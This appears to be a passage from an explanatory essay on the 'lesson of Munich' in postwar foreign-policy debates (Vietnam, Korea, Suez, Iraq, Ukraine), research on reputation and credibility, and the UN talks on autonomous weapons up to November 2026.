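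The four governments agreed about inspections, but they could not learn what Iran's leaders now wanted by bombing the country, whether for two months or ten. One would expect a government to refuse inspections if it were secretly building a bomb, but also if it had suffered two rounds of attacks on its nuclear sites and did not want its enemies to know which parts had survived. Stalin had a similar reason for keeping inspectors away from his plants in 1946. Analysts who treated Iraq's secrecy as proof of hidden weapons in 2002 were badly wrong, though those who trusted appearances before 1991 had also been wrong.

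The attacks had probably lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild an enrichment industry. They had also left inspectors able to see much less, so an attempt to turn the remaining uranium into a bomb might now go unnoticed for longer. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in her policy brief that Iran's leaders seemed divided about building a weapon and that an attack might unite them in favour. By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that they had decided to build one, and inspectors could not check whether they had.

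## How the lesson of Munich has been used since 1945

The lesson of Munich is the claim that yielding to an aggressor invites further aggression. American presidents have used it to argue for wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, and it is now a standard argument in debates about Ukraine. Record (2008) writes in *Retiring Hitler and "Appeasement" from the National Security Debate* that every president since the Second World War except Jimmy Carter had routinely invoked it.

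Before 1938 appeasement was a respectable word for settling quarrels by negotiation. In 1950 Churchill still defended appeasement from strength as "magnanimous and noble", though he called appeasement from weakness and fear "futile and fatal".

### The argument behind the lesson

The lesson depends on three premises:

- The opponent has unlimited aims, so no concession will satisfy it.
- Yielding signals weakness, so a concession encourages the opponent to demand more.
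- Firmness now would cost less than a war later.

In terms of the act-now-or-wait inequality, the first premise implies that a later war is very likely, the second that a concession makes it even more likely, and the third that it would be worse than an early war.

People can accept one premise without the others. When American officials argued about Soviet aims in 1950, Dean Acheson and Paul Nitze believed that the Soviet Union was set on destroying the United States, according to *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998). Their opponents, led by George Kennan, replied that Stalin, unlike Hitler, did not want war but would expand wherever he found weakness. Kennan's view still supports firmness, but applied more selectively and at lower cost.

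A concession can also be harmful because of what the opponent gains, as at Munich, regardless of what it concludes about the other side's resolve.

"Firmness" can mean a threat that makes the opponent back down, or a war fought sooner. Record argues that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred, so a firm stand would have changed his timing but not his goals. If so, the popular lesson that a bully retreats when somebody stands up to him is wrong even about Munich. Hitler did retreat over Austria in 1934, but only temporarily, which tends to support Record's argument.

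Murray thinks the Allies would have fought much the same war on better terms in 1938. Record replies that Britain and France had neither the means nor the public support for a preventive war, but he does not answer Murray's point. Britain and France would not have had to start a war in September 1938, because Hitler was about to invade a French ally.

Whether a government should concede or fight depends on how likely it thinks the opponent is to have unlimited aims. Suppose a concession does 10 units of harm, a war now does 40, and a later war does 100. After a concession, the later war comes only if the opponent has unlimited aims, which has probability u. Conceding then has an expected harm of 10 + 100u, so fighting now is better when u exceeds 0.3. A government that puts u at 20% should concede, while one that puts it at 50% should fight. People looking back at Hitler put u at 100%, which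 makes the decision look much easier than it was.

### Vietnam, 1965

On 21 July 1965 President Johnson met his advisers to decide whether to send another 100,000 soldiers to South Vietnam. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against it, and three senior colleagues attacked his arguments. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, said that staying out carried a greater risk of a third world war than going in. "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" he asked.

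Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, uses Lodge's remark to show the logical form of a historical analogy. Two events share one feature, the first event also had a second feature, and the speaker infers that the second event will have it too. Lodge's argument was that the West was indolent at Munich and a world war followed, so if the West was indolent again and abandoned Vietnam, another world war would follow. The inference holds only if indolence caused the first war and the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that people reason the same way, with the same weaknesses, when they choose a restaurant for a date.

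*Analogies at War* lists six tasks for which policymakers use an analogy: to define the situation, judge the stakes, find a prescription, and assess each option's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. One of the three analogies that competed over Vietnam was Dien Bien Phu, the fortress in northern Vietnam where the French army surrendered to Ho Chi Minh's forces in 1954.

| Task | Munich | Korea | Dien Bien Phu |
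|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Aggression by a dictatorship | A communist north attacking a non-communist south | A nationalist movement fighting a foreign army |
| Judge the stakes | A third world war | The security of Asia and trust in American promises | Limited, since France survived its defeat |
| Prescribe | Do not yield | Send American troops | Cut losses and negotiate |
| Chance of success | Good, if the response is early | Good, since South Korea survived | Poor |
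| Morality | Resisting an aggressor is right | Defending a victim of invasion is right | Doubtful |
| Dangers | A worse war if nobody acts | Chinese intervention if the war spreads north | A long war that voters stop supporting |

Munich gave Johnson's advisers a reason to intervene but little guidance about how. Their options ranged from keeping the existing force to calling up the reserves and bombing North Vietnam much more heavily. Khong attributes their choice mainly to the Korean War. China had entered that war when American troops came near its border, so Johnson escalated in stages and tried not to alarm China. Ball relied on the analogy of Dien Bien Phu, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered him with a memorandum arguing that the United States was not in France's position because it was not a colonial power and was far stronger.

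The record suggests that presidents both believed the Munich analogy and used it to mobilise the public. The best evidence that they believed it, and did not just pick it to justify a policy they had already chosen, is that officials used analogies in closed meetings, where they had colleagues to persuade but no voters. Johnson later told the historian Doris Kearns that leaving Vietnam would have meant "doing exactly what [Neville] Chamberlain did". The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, cite a 1965 Defense Department memorandum that attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to America's reputation.

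In 1954 Eisenhower appealed to the lesson of Munich in a letter to Churchill, who had opposed the 1938 agreement. He asked for joint action to save the French in Indochina and recalled the failure to stop Hitler "in unity and in time". Churchill refused, and Eisenhower did not intervene alone.

About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the war that Johnson expanded, and North Vietnam won it in 1975. Communists also took Laos and Cambodia. But no world war followed, and by 1979 Vietnam was fighting both Cambodia and China. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, argued that the American effort had given the rest of South-East Asia ten years to become stable enough to resist. If he was right, the war brought a regional benefit, though a much smaller one than Lodge had in mind.

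### Korea, Suez, the Gulf and Iraq

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman believed that communism was acting "just as Hitler and the Japanese had acted". He sent troops, although his government had until then considered the peninsula unimportant to American security. American and allied forces saved South Korea, driving the invaders back within months. They could have stopped near the old border, but they advanced towards China. General Douglas MacArthur, their commander, protested that halting short of the Yalu river, on the Chinese frontier, would be appeasement like Britain's of Hitler. China attacked in force that autumn. MacArthur's use of the Munich lesson thus helped to turn a victory into a stalemate, and the war went on until 1953, ending close to where it had begun.

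Anthony Eden had resigned as British foreign secretary early in 1938 and had judged Hitler better than most. As prime minister in 1956, he compared Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal with Hitler's occupation of the Rhineland, and saw each as the first step in a larger plan. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt. Eisenhower did not accept that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was another Hitler, and his pressure forced them to withdraw. Eden resigned within weeks. Nasser kept the canal and became more popular than ever in the Arab world.

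After Saddam Hussein conquered Kuwait in August 1990, President George H. W. Bush sent troops to Saudi Arabia and declared that "appeasement does not work". A large coalition drove the Iraqi army out early the next year, with a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, used the lesson again in August 2002. He argued that attacking Hitler at the time of Munich would have meant an immediate war, but that the war that came later was much worse. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed.

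Applying the lesson worked best in Korea, before the advance to the Yalu, and in Kuwait. In both places an army had already crossed a border, and the first aim was to push it back. Truman and the elder Bush did not need to know whether their opponents had unlimited aims, since undoing the invasion was arguably worthwhile anyway. Eden and the younger Bush had to predict what Nasser and Saddam would do years later. These cases are too few to prove a rule, but the lesson seems most reliable when leaders already have other good reasons to act.

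Policymakers sometimes choose a different analogy. In public, President Kennedy drew on the 1930s during the Cuban missile crisis. In private, he also worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914, and that an American air strike would look like Pearl Harbor in reverse. Khong believes these worries made Kennedy more cautious and helped him choose a naval blockade over bombing the missiles.

### Ukraine, 2014–2022

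In February and March 2014, after protests drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Russian troops seized Crimea and Russia annexed it. Russia then armed a revolt in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and sent in regular troops when the rebels were losing. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. None of them had promised to fight for Ukraine, so it had no equivalent of Czechoslovakia's treaty with France.

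Western governments suspended Russia from the G8 group of large economies, froze the assets of some officials and businessmen, and banned them from travelling. They did not impose wider restrictions on Russian banks, arms and oil technology until the end of July, after a missile fired from rebel territory destroyed a Malaysian airliner and killed 298 people. The European Union, which got roughly a third of its gas from Russia, left gas out of the sanctions, much as the League had left oil out of its sanctions on Italy. In 2015 European companies agreed to help build another gas pipeline, Nord Stream 2, from Russia to Germany.

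President Obama sent Ukraine trainers and equipment but no lethal weapons. He thought Ukraine mattered far more to Russia than to the United States, so Russia would always be willing to go further. He was in much the same position as the distant ally in the earlier example. President Trump approved the sale of anti-tank missiles at the end of 2017.

Ukraine and Russia both used the eight years after 2014 to prepare. Ukraine's defence minister reported in 2014 that only about 6,000 of the country's infantry were ready for combat, but by 2022 Ukraine had a much larger army with years of experience in the Donbas. Russia built up foreign reserves of about $630 billion. As with Britain and Germany in 1938–39, the delay strengthened both sides in different ways, so it is difficult to say who gained more.

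American intelligence detected the Russian build-up in 2021, and the government published much of what it knew. The United States and its allies threatened severe sanctions but ruled out sending troops to fight. Britain flew about 2,000 anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January 2022. In an essay that month for Project Syndicate, the historian Harold James wrote that cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the international payments system, might do little harm at first because Russia had prepared for it, and could set off defaults in the West. Germany and some other countries thought an energy embargo would hurt them more than Russia.

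James also warned against the "facile dictum" that one should never appease dictators, and thought war was not inevitable because both sides had so little to gain. Russia invaded on 24 February. His warning that Russia would meet strong resistance and suffer heavy casualties was much better than most forecasts, but it did not help him predict what President Putin would do.

Within days, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, which few people had expected, and cut several banks off from SWIFT. The European Union stopped importing Russian crude oil by sea in December 2022 but kept buying gas. Weapons also came in stages. Ukraine received American long-range rocket launchers in June 2022, Western tanks in early 2023 and F-16 fighters in the summer of 2024, each after months of argument about how Russia might react.

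Chakhoyan (2026) argues in *Europe's Peaceful Future Begins Where Illusions End* that Europe's fear of provoking Putin led to the escalation Europe wanted to avoid. Defenders of sending weapons to Ukraine gradually can reply that Russia has not used nuclear weapons or attacked NATO. Neither argument is conclusive, because nobody knows how Russia would have reacted if all the weapons had arrived in 2022.

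### The Munich comparison over Ukraine

Eleven days before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, newspapers quoted Britain's defence secretary, Ben Wallace, as saying there was "a whiff of Munich in the air" about some Western governments' efforts to satisfy Putin. President Zelensky criticised appeasement the following week at the annual Munich Security Conference.

The comparison resurfaced in February 2025, when Trump, back in office, telephoned Putin, and the US defence secretary called a return to Ukraine's pre-2014 borders unrealistic. On 14 February, as American officials arrived for that year's Munich conference, the historian Timothy Snyder published one of the fullest cases for the comparison.

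Snyder argues that Hitler and Putin both denied that a neighbouring democracy was a legitimate state, claimed to be protecting a minority there, and prepared a quick invasion. The great difference, he says, is that Ukraine fought and Czechoslovakia did not. If Czechoslovakia had fought, he suggests, the German army might have got stuck in the mountains, Britain and France might have begun to send aid, and Hitler might not have had the easy victories that made him so confident. In Snyder's view, Ukraine's resistance has kept Europe in an extended 1938, before a wider war. Forcing Ukraine to surrender would bring that war closer, because Russia could use Ukraine's people, factories and farmland to fight it, just as Germany used Czech tanks.

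Snyder's argument about resources seems to be his strongest, because it does not depend on knowing Putin's intentions. But Russia could take over Ukraine's tanks more easily than its army, because Ukrainians who have fought Russia for years would make unwilling recruits. In *Peace*, Applebaum (2026) expects that a guerrilla war would follow if Ukraine's front line broke. That would be terrible for Ukraine and dangerous for its neighbours, but it would also tie down a large part of the Russian army.

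Responsible Statecraft's *It's time to retire the Munich analogy* rejects the comparison because it disputes the first premise. It argues that Russia invaded Ukraine to limit Western influence in part of the former Soviet Union and has no plan to conquer NATO members, whereas Hitler's aims required a general European war. It also warns that treating every opponent as an existential enemy can cause the catastrophe that the lesson is meant to prevent.

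Both sides would do better to specify whether they are arguing about unlimited Russian aims in Ukraine or in the rest of Europe. Putin's denial that Ukraine is a real nation is good evidence that part of its territory will not satisfy him for long. It is much weaker evidence that he would attack Poland, which has allies with nuclear weapons. One can therefore reasonably distrust a settlement that leaves Ukraine defenceless without believing that Russia would soon invade the rest of Europe.

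The choice facing outside powers is different too. In 1938 Britain and France had to decide whether to go to war themselves. Since 2022 Ukraine's supporters have been able to pay for its defence and let it do the fighting. They lose and risk much less this way than they would in a direct war with Russia, which could become nuclear, so the case for firmness is easier to make. Ukraine still suffers heavy losses and has to decide how long the fighting is worth them.

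According to Applebaum, the United States has made no new material contribution to the war since January 2025, and Ukraine has held on with support from Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and others. European governments kept supporting Ukraine after the American withdrawal instead of leaving it to others. In Diekmann's experiments, too, the player who clearly gave up the least by acting usually acted. But in October 2026 Bulgaria's prime minister called for a halt to aid, and the leaders of the French and German far right were making similar demands.

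That month, Putin proposed settling the war at a meeting with Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, without Zelensky. Blumenthal (2026), in *The Trump-Putin love story's next chapter*, recalled that the Czechs had not been at Munich either. TSN's *У Чехії провели паралель між Україною та Мюнхеном-1938* (2026) reports that Jana Černochová, a former Czech defence minister, made the same comparison. Serhii Plokhy, a Harvard historian, instead drew a comparison with the Yalta conference of 1945, where the American, British and Soviet leaders settled much of Europe's future. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine should walk away from peace talks rather than legitimize capitulation* (2026), he advised Ukraine to leave the talks if the terms amounted to surrender.

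These comparisons are accurate about who would take part in the talks. They give a good moral reason to object, and a practical one, since Ukraine might refuse to carry out a deal it had not made. But excluding the victim did not cause the war in 1939, so a similar procedure is little evidence of what Russia would do afterwards. Sheremeta (2026), in *Appeasement Only Invites Aggression*, gets closer to the real issue by asking why supporters of territorial concessions believe Putin would be satisfied. He illustrates the danger with a boy at his school who took his money and kept coming back for more. The boy's behaviour fits the second premise well but is not evidence about how states behave.

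### Do leaders remember each other's retreats?

Daryl Press, a political scientist, looked for evidence of the second premise in the records of governments facing a threat. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) finds that in the crises before the Second World War, German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. They did not judge the threats by whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press reaches similar conclusions about the Berlin crises of 1958–61 and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders in those crises judged a threat by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to.

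The American and British governments should have been especially ready to doubt Soviet threats over Berlin, because the Soviet Union kept setting deadlines and letting them pass. The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"* quotes an odd result from Press's book, that leaders who ignore an enemy's record when judging its credibility still assume the enemy will judge them by theirs. Dartmouth, where Press taught, quotes his view that countries fighting for a reputation have wasted "vast sums of money and, much worse, thousands of lives".

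The best-known evidence against Press is a speech Hitler gave to his senior commanders on 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland. *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)* translates one passage as "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich." The Nuremberg prosecutors' version, *Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland*, has "little worms" instead of "small fry". Hitler also recalled that he had taken great risks before, above all in the Rhineland, and had been proved right.

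Most of the speech, though, is about the balance of power. Hitler told the commanders that Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent and had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, and that its navy would not be much stronger before 1941 or 1942. He said that France was short of men and had obsolete artillery, that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east, and that Stalin was about to sign a pact. He expected these advantages to disappear within two or three years and concluded that it was better to fight now. This is the reasoning of a declining state in Fearon's model, and it did not depend on his having met Chamberlain.

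The remark about Munich is therefore evidence for the second premise, but it is one remark in a long argument. Hitler also had a reason to insult the enemy, since he said at the start that he wanted to strengthen his listeners' confidence. He misjudged the "small fry", thinking they would probably stay out of the war, and they declared war twelve days later. The concession at Munich may have encouraged him to underestimate them, which would have made it harder for Britain to deter him the following year.

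That attempt at deterrence failed for other reasons as well. *Deterrence in 1939* (Alexandroff and Rosecrance, 2011) argues that Britain tried to deter Germany after Hitler occupied Prague, but could only threaten it with defeat in the long run. The threat did not restrain Hitler because Germany's short-term prospects looked so good. The speech supports this, since he told his commanders that nobody was counting on a long war. Britain's firmness in 1939 was not enough without an army that could help Poland.

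### A statistical test

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's 2015 study, *Revisiting Reputation*, looked for the effect of reputation in a much larger set of cases, using a database of 2,332 threats, displays and uses of military force between states from 1816 to 2001. For every pair of countries in every year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They also gave a country a score for bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without fighting. The score was highest the year after the country yielded and fell by a tenth of its initial value each year, reaching zero after a decade.

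They then estimated how much a recent retreat changed the chance of a new challenge, controlling for each side's military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and great-power status. They also controlled for how many disputes the country had been in, because a state that is often in disputes has more chances both to retreat and to be challenged.

| Comparison | Estimated effect |
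|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding in the past ten years | More than twice as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, leaving out challenges from the state it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded last year in a dispute over territory | More than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge |
| No military victory in the past ten years, against a victory last year | About 50% more likely |

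The first figure was more than two and a half times without the allowance for past disputes, so a small part of the apparent effect came from some countries being more quarrelsome. The result held with a different database of crises and in comparisons of different years for the same pair of countries. A change of leader did not noticeably repair a bad reputation.

These are large relative effects on a rare event. A country with twenty possible challengers, each with a 0.5% chance of starting a dispute in an ordinary year, can expect about one challenge every ten years. Doubling the risk makes that one every five years, if the effect does not fade. Many would be minor, such as a display of force at a border, and very few would lead to anything like the Second World War.

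In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what other governments believe but measure only how earlier disputes ended. In her view, they have shown that states good at winning disputes get into fewer of them later. This is a serious problem because a country may yield when it is weakening in ways that an index of population, industry and troops misses, and rivals who notice the weakness may then challenge it for that reason. Comparing the same pair of countries over time controls for their permanent differences but not for a recent decline.

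In her own research on American threats, she writes that from 1945 to 2007 the United States always carried out the threats it made to force another state to change its behaviour in a crisis. But after the Cold War these threats failed more often than they succeeded. Saddam Hussein believed in 2003 that the United States would attack and still refused to give way. She argues that weak states expect the United States to start a war but doubt that it will accept the losses needed to finish one. A record of using force may therefore do little for a state's credibility if it always uses force in ways that keep its own losses low.

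Experiments can more easily separate the effects of beliefs from those of strength. Tingley and Walter had people play a game in which a defender faces a series of challengers and can fight or give way to each. Players who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge it. Since the researchers set the payoffs, hidden military weakness cannot explain the result. But players in a laboratory have little other information about a defender, whereas governments have spies, embassies and satellite photographs.

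Press and his critics may be looking at different points in a dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that a country's retreat changes what other governments think it cares about, and that this happens mostly before a crisis, when those governments are deciding whether to start one. Once troops are moving, leaders discuss the troops and may never mention the old retreat, even though it helped convince them that the country would not fight.

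Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had preferred deals to force ever since Suez and had recently given way over Rhodesia. He wrongly concluded that it would not fight for the Falklands. Eden had gone to war over Suez in 1956 partly because of the lesson of Munich, but a quarter of a century later Costa Méndez took Britain's forced withdrawal as evidence of weakness. An attack meant to show strength can fail badly if the attacker then has to stop.

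*Dovish Reputation Theory*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, examines when fighting to demonstrate resolve backfires. Vietnam is a likely example, because American voters were reluctant to fight elsewhere for years afterwards. Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst whom Pfundstein Chamberlain quotes, dismissed the popular claim that Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 had encouraged Putin to seize Crimea. He called such reasoning about a nuclear superpower "senseless". Lukyanov is hardly neutral, but Russia did have very different stakes in the two crises.

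Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2021) write in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* that newer research is moving towards agreement that reputation matters under some conditions. The statistical results suggest that past behaviour matters much more in a similar dispute with the same opponent than in a different dispute far away. This gives some support to the claim that conceding the Sudetenland made a demand on Poland more likely, but very little to Lodge's claim that leaving Vietnam would start a world war.

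### The cases people forget

Selection bias also makes the lesson more persuasive, because the concessions people remember are not typical of all those that states have made. People are more likely to remember a concession if a world war followed than if decades of peace did. Suppose that states make 100 concessions, 20 of which lead to war. If people remember all 20 of those but only 8 of the other 80, they will think that concessions lead to war 71% of the time (20 of 28) rather than 20%.

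Britain's concessions to the United States between 1896 and 1903 are among the forgotten cases of appeasement. Record describes how Britain submitted a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, let the United States build and fortify a canal across Central America, and accepted a border between Alaska and Canada that favoured the Americans. The United States was a rising and sometimes belligerent power, but it did not respond by demanding Canada. Britain could move warships back to Europe, and it later gained an ally in two world wars. However, none of the concessions affected Britain's vital interests, and American aims turned out to be limited.

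Successful firmness is just as easy to forget. If a threat works, nothing happens, and nobody can be sure the other side would have attacked without it. Snyder makes this point by imagining that the Czechs had resisted. Historians would have recorded a "Sudeten War", and nobody would have thanked the Czechs for preventing something much worse. The lesson's critics should allow for this when they list its failures, because Vietnam and Iraq, like Munich, are easier to remember than threats that worked.

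People tend to remember the failures of the policy their governments tried last. Khong notes that British and French leaders in the 1930s blamed the First World War on overreaction and rigid diplomacy, which made them more conciliatory towards Germany. Their wish to avoid another 1914 helped to produce the Munich agreement, and the later wish to avoid another Munich helped to produce the Vietnam War. In the 1980s, opponents of American policy in Central America warned of "another Vietnam".

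A fairer test would collect every case in which a state had to choose between yielding and standing firm, and only then look at how each one ended. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo come closer to this than any historical analogy does, because their data include the years in which nothing happened. But they count a country as yielding only if the dispute involved at least a threat or display of force. This leaves out concessions made in ordinary negotiations, which may be the ones most likely to turn out well.

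## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drawing up rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. Some armies have begun using the weapons in the meantime. Nobody yet knows how this slow response will end, whereas people who argue from Munich already know the outcome.

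An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the experts in the talks, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if its pilot picks out a tank and lets software steer the last few hundred metres, because a person chose the target. Software that proposes targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon either.

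### How one state can block a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The most recent, adopted in 2003, covers unexploded munitions left behind by war.

The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a text fails if any one of them objects. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that nobody objects would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. At 95%, it would be about one in 700, although a text that needed only a two-thirds vote would almost certainly pass. In reality governments influence each other, and a small state will rarely hold out alone. The rule matters most when the objecting state can ignore the others' disapproval. The consensus rule is almost the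 reverse of the volunteer's dilemma, in which one willing state is enough.

A state can also use the rule to stop a meeting from starting. In 2023 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, and the annual meeting lost more than a day, according to *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). Russia did the same a year later to restrict the role of observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

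The argument for consensus is that a ban is of limited use if the states with the most advanced weapons reject it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the United States arguing in 2025 that the talks needed both quality and consensus.

### Thirteen years of mandates

| Year | What CCW members decided |
|---|---|
| 2013 | To hold an informal meeting of experts the next year |
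| 2016 | To set up a formal expert group |
| 2021 | That the group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | That it should formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", by 2026 |
| 2026 | That it should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 |

The expert group's first substantial result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which members endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. But they are not binding, and they do not specify how much control a person must keep.

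In 2021 Russia and other opponents stopped the group from submitting a report on its proceedings, according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. That December, the review conference gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the states that opposed a ban.

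Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 one of its committees called on the CCW to move on to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution but voted against the 2026 one, as did Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

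Support was also growing inside the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft good enough to begin negotiations, and a year later more than 70 took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after American and Russian negotiators had removed provisions on ethics and oversight. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation as its source for the removals.

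### The decision of 21 November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to Schialer's text at the review conference in Geneva. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but gives a specific account of the wording. By Thursday evening, members had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed words. On Friday night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning,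 the text still said that members would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Members therefore agreed that the expert group would draft an international instrument over two years, but not that it would be a treaty or forbid anything. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework after drafting. Members will then decide by consensus, so any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

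The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". It was a modest step beyond the 2023 mandate, since the group may now write a whole instrument instead of only elements of one. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that any text must consider states' defence interests. The United States also preferred voluntary norms, with each government applying the laws of war itself, but seems to have been more willing to compromise. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling while the Americans looked for a consensus text, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The American delegation had nevertheless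 suggested a five-year timetable.

China was among the states that said they supported, or were open to, a new protocol. This may commit it to little, because few armies would want the weapons it has proposed to ban. In 2018 China said that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them as weapons that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately and that learned in ways their makers had not expected. China also risked little by supporting a protocol that Russia was sure to block.

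Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. The 163 votes in October were for an "instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure for the conference, and Jurist explains that this figure includes states merely open to negotiating a binding instrument. France and Germany are hard to classify. They joined fifty states calling for a strict negotiating mandate in October (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026)), but by the end of the conference the Guardian listed them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

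### What armies were using meanwhile

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards autonomy, because a drone that can steer itself does not need a radio link to its pilot. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without an operator. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that software for the final approach raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. By August 2026 the New York Times was reporting civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

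Even campaigners for a ban said that armies had used drones that choose their own targets in some instances but not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The United States was preparing for wider use of autonomous weapons. Nine days after the Geneva decision, an internal Pentagon memo set 1 October 2027 as the target date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. The command would bring together the armed forces' drone programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If both keep to schedule, the command will start work about a year before the experts finish writing.

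In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, people mainly used AI to help them choose targets. Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The American military reportedly wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A hundred officers sharing that work would each have six minutes per decision. Maven would fall outside the experts' definition as long as officers approved every target, however little time they had.

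One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role is disputed. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

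These statements could all be true. If the records wrongly listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed them correctly and an officer could still have approved the strike. A rule that only required human approval would not have prevented this, but a rule about how recent the intelligence must be, or how much time an officer must have to check it, might have.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

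In October 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea in 1986. American officials resisted a ban until September 1995. The Pentagon was then developing portable lasers that could have blinded soldiers, and a Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale.

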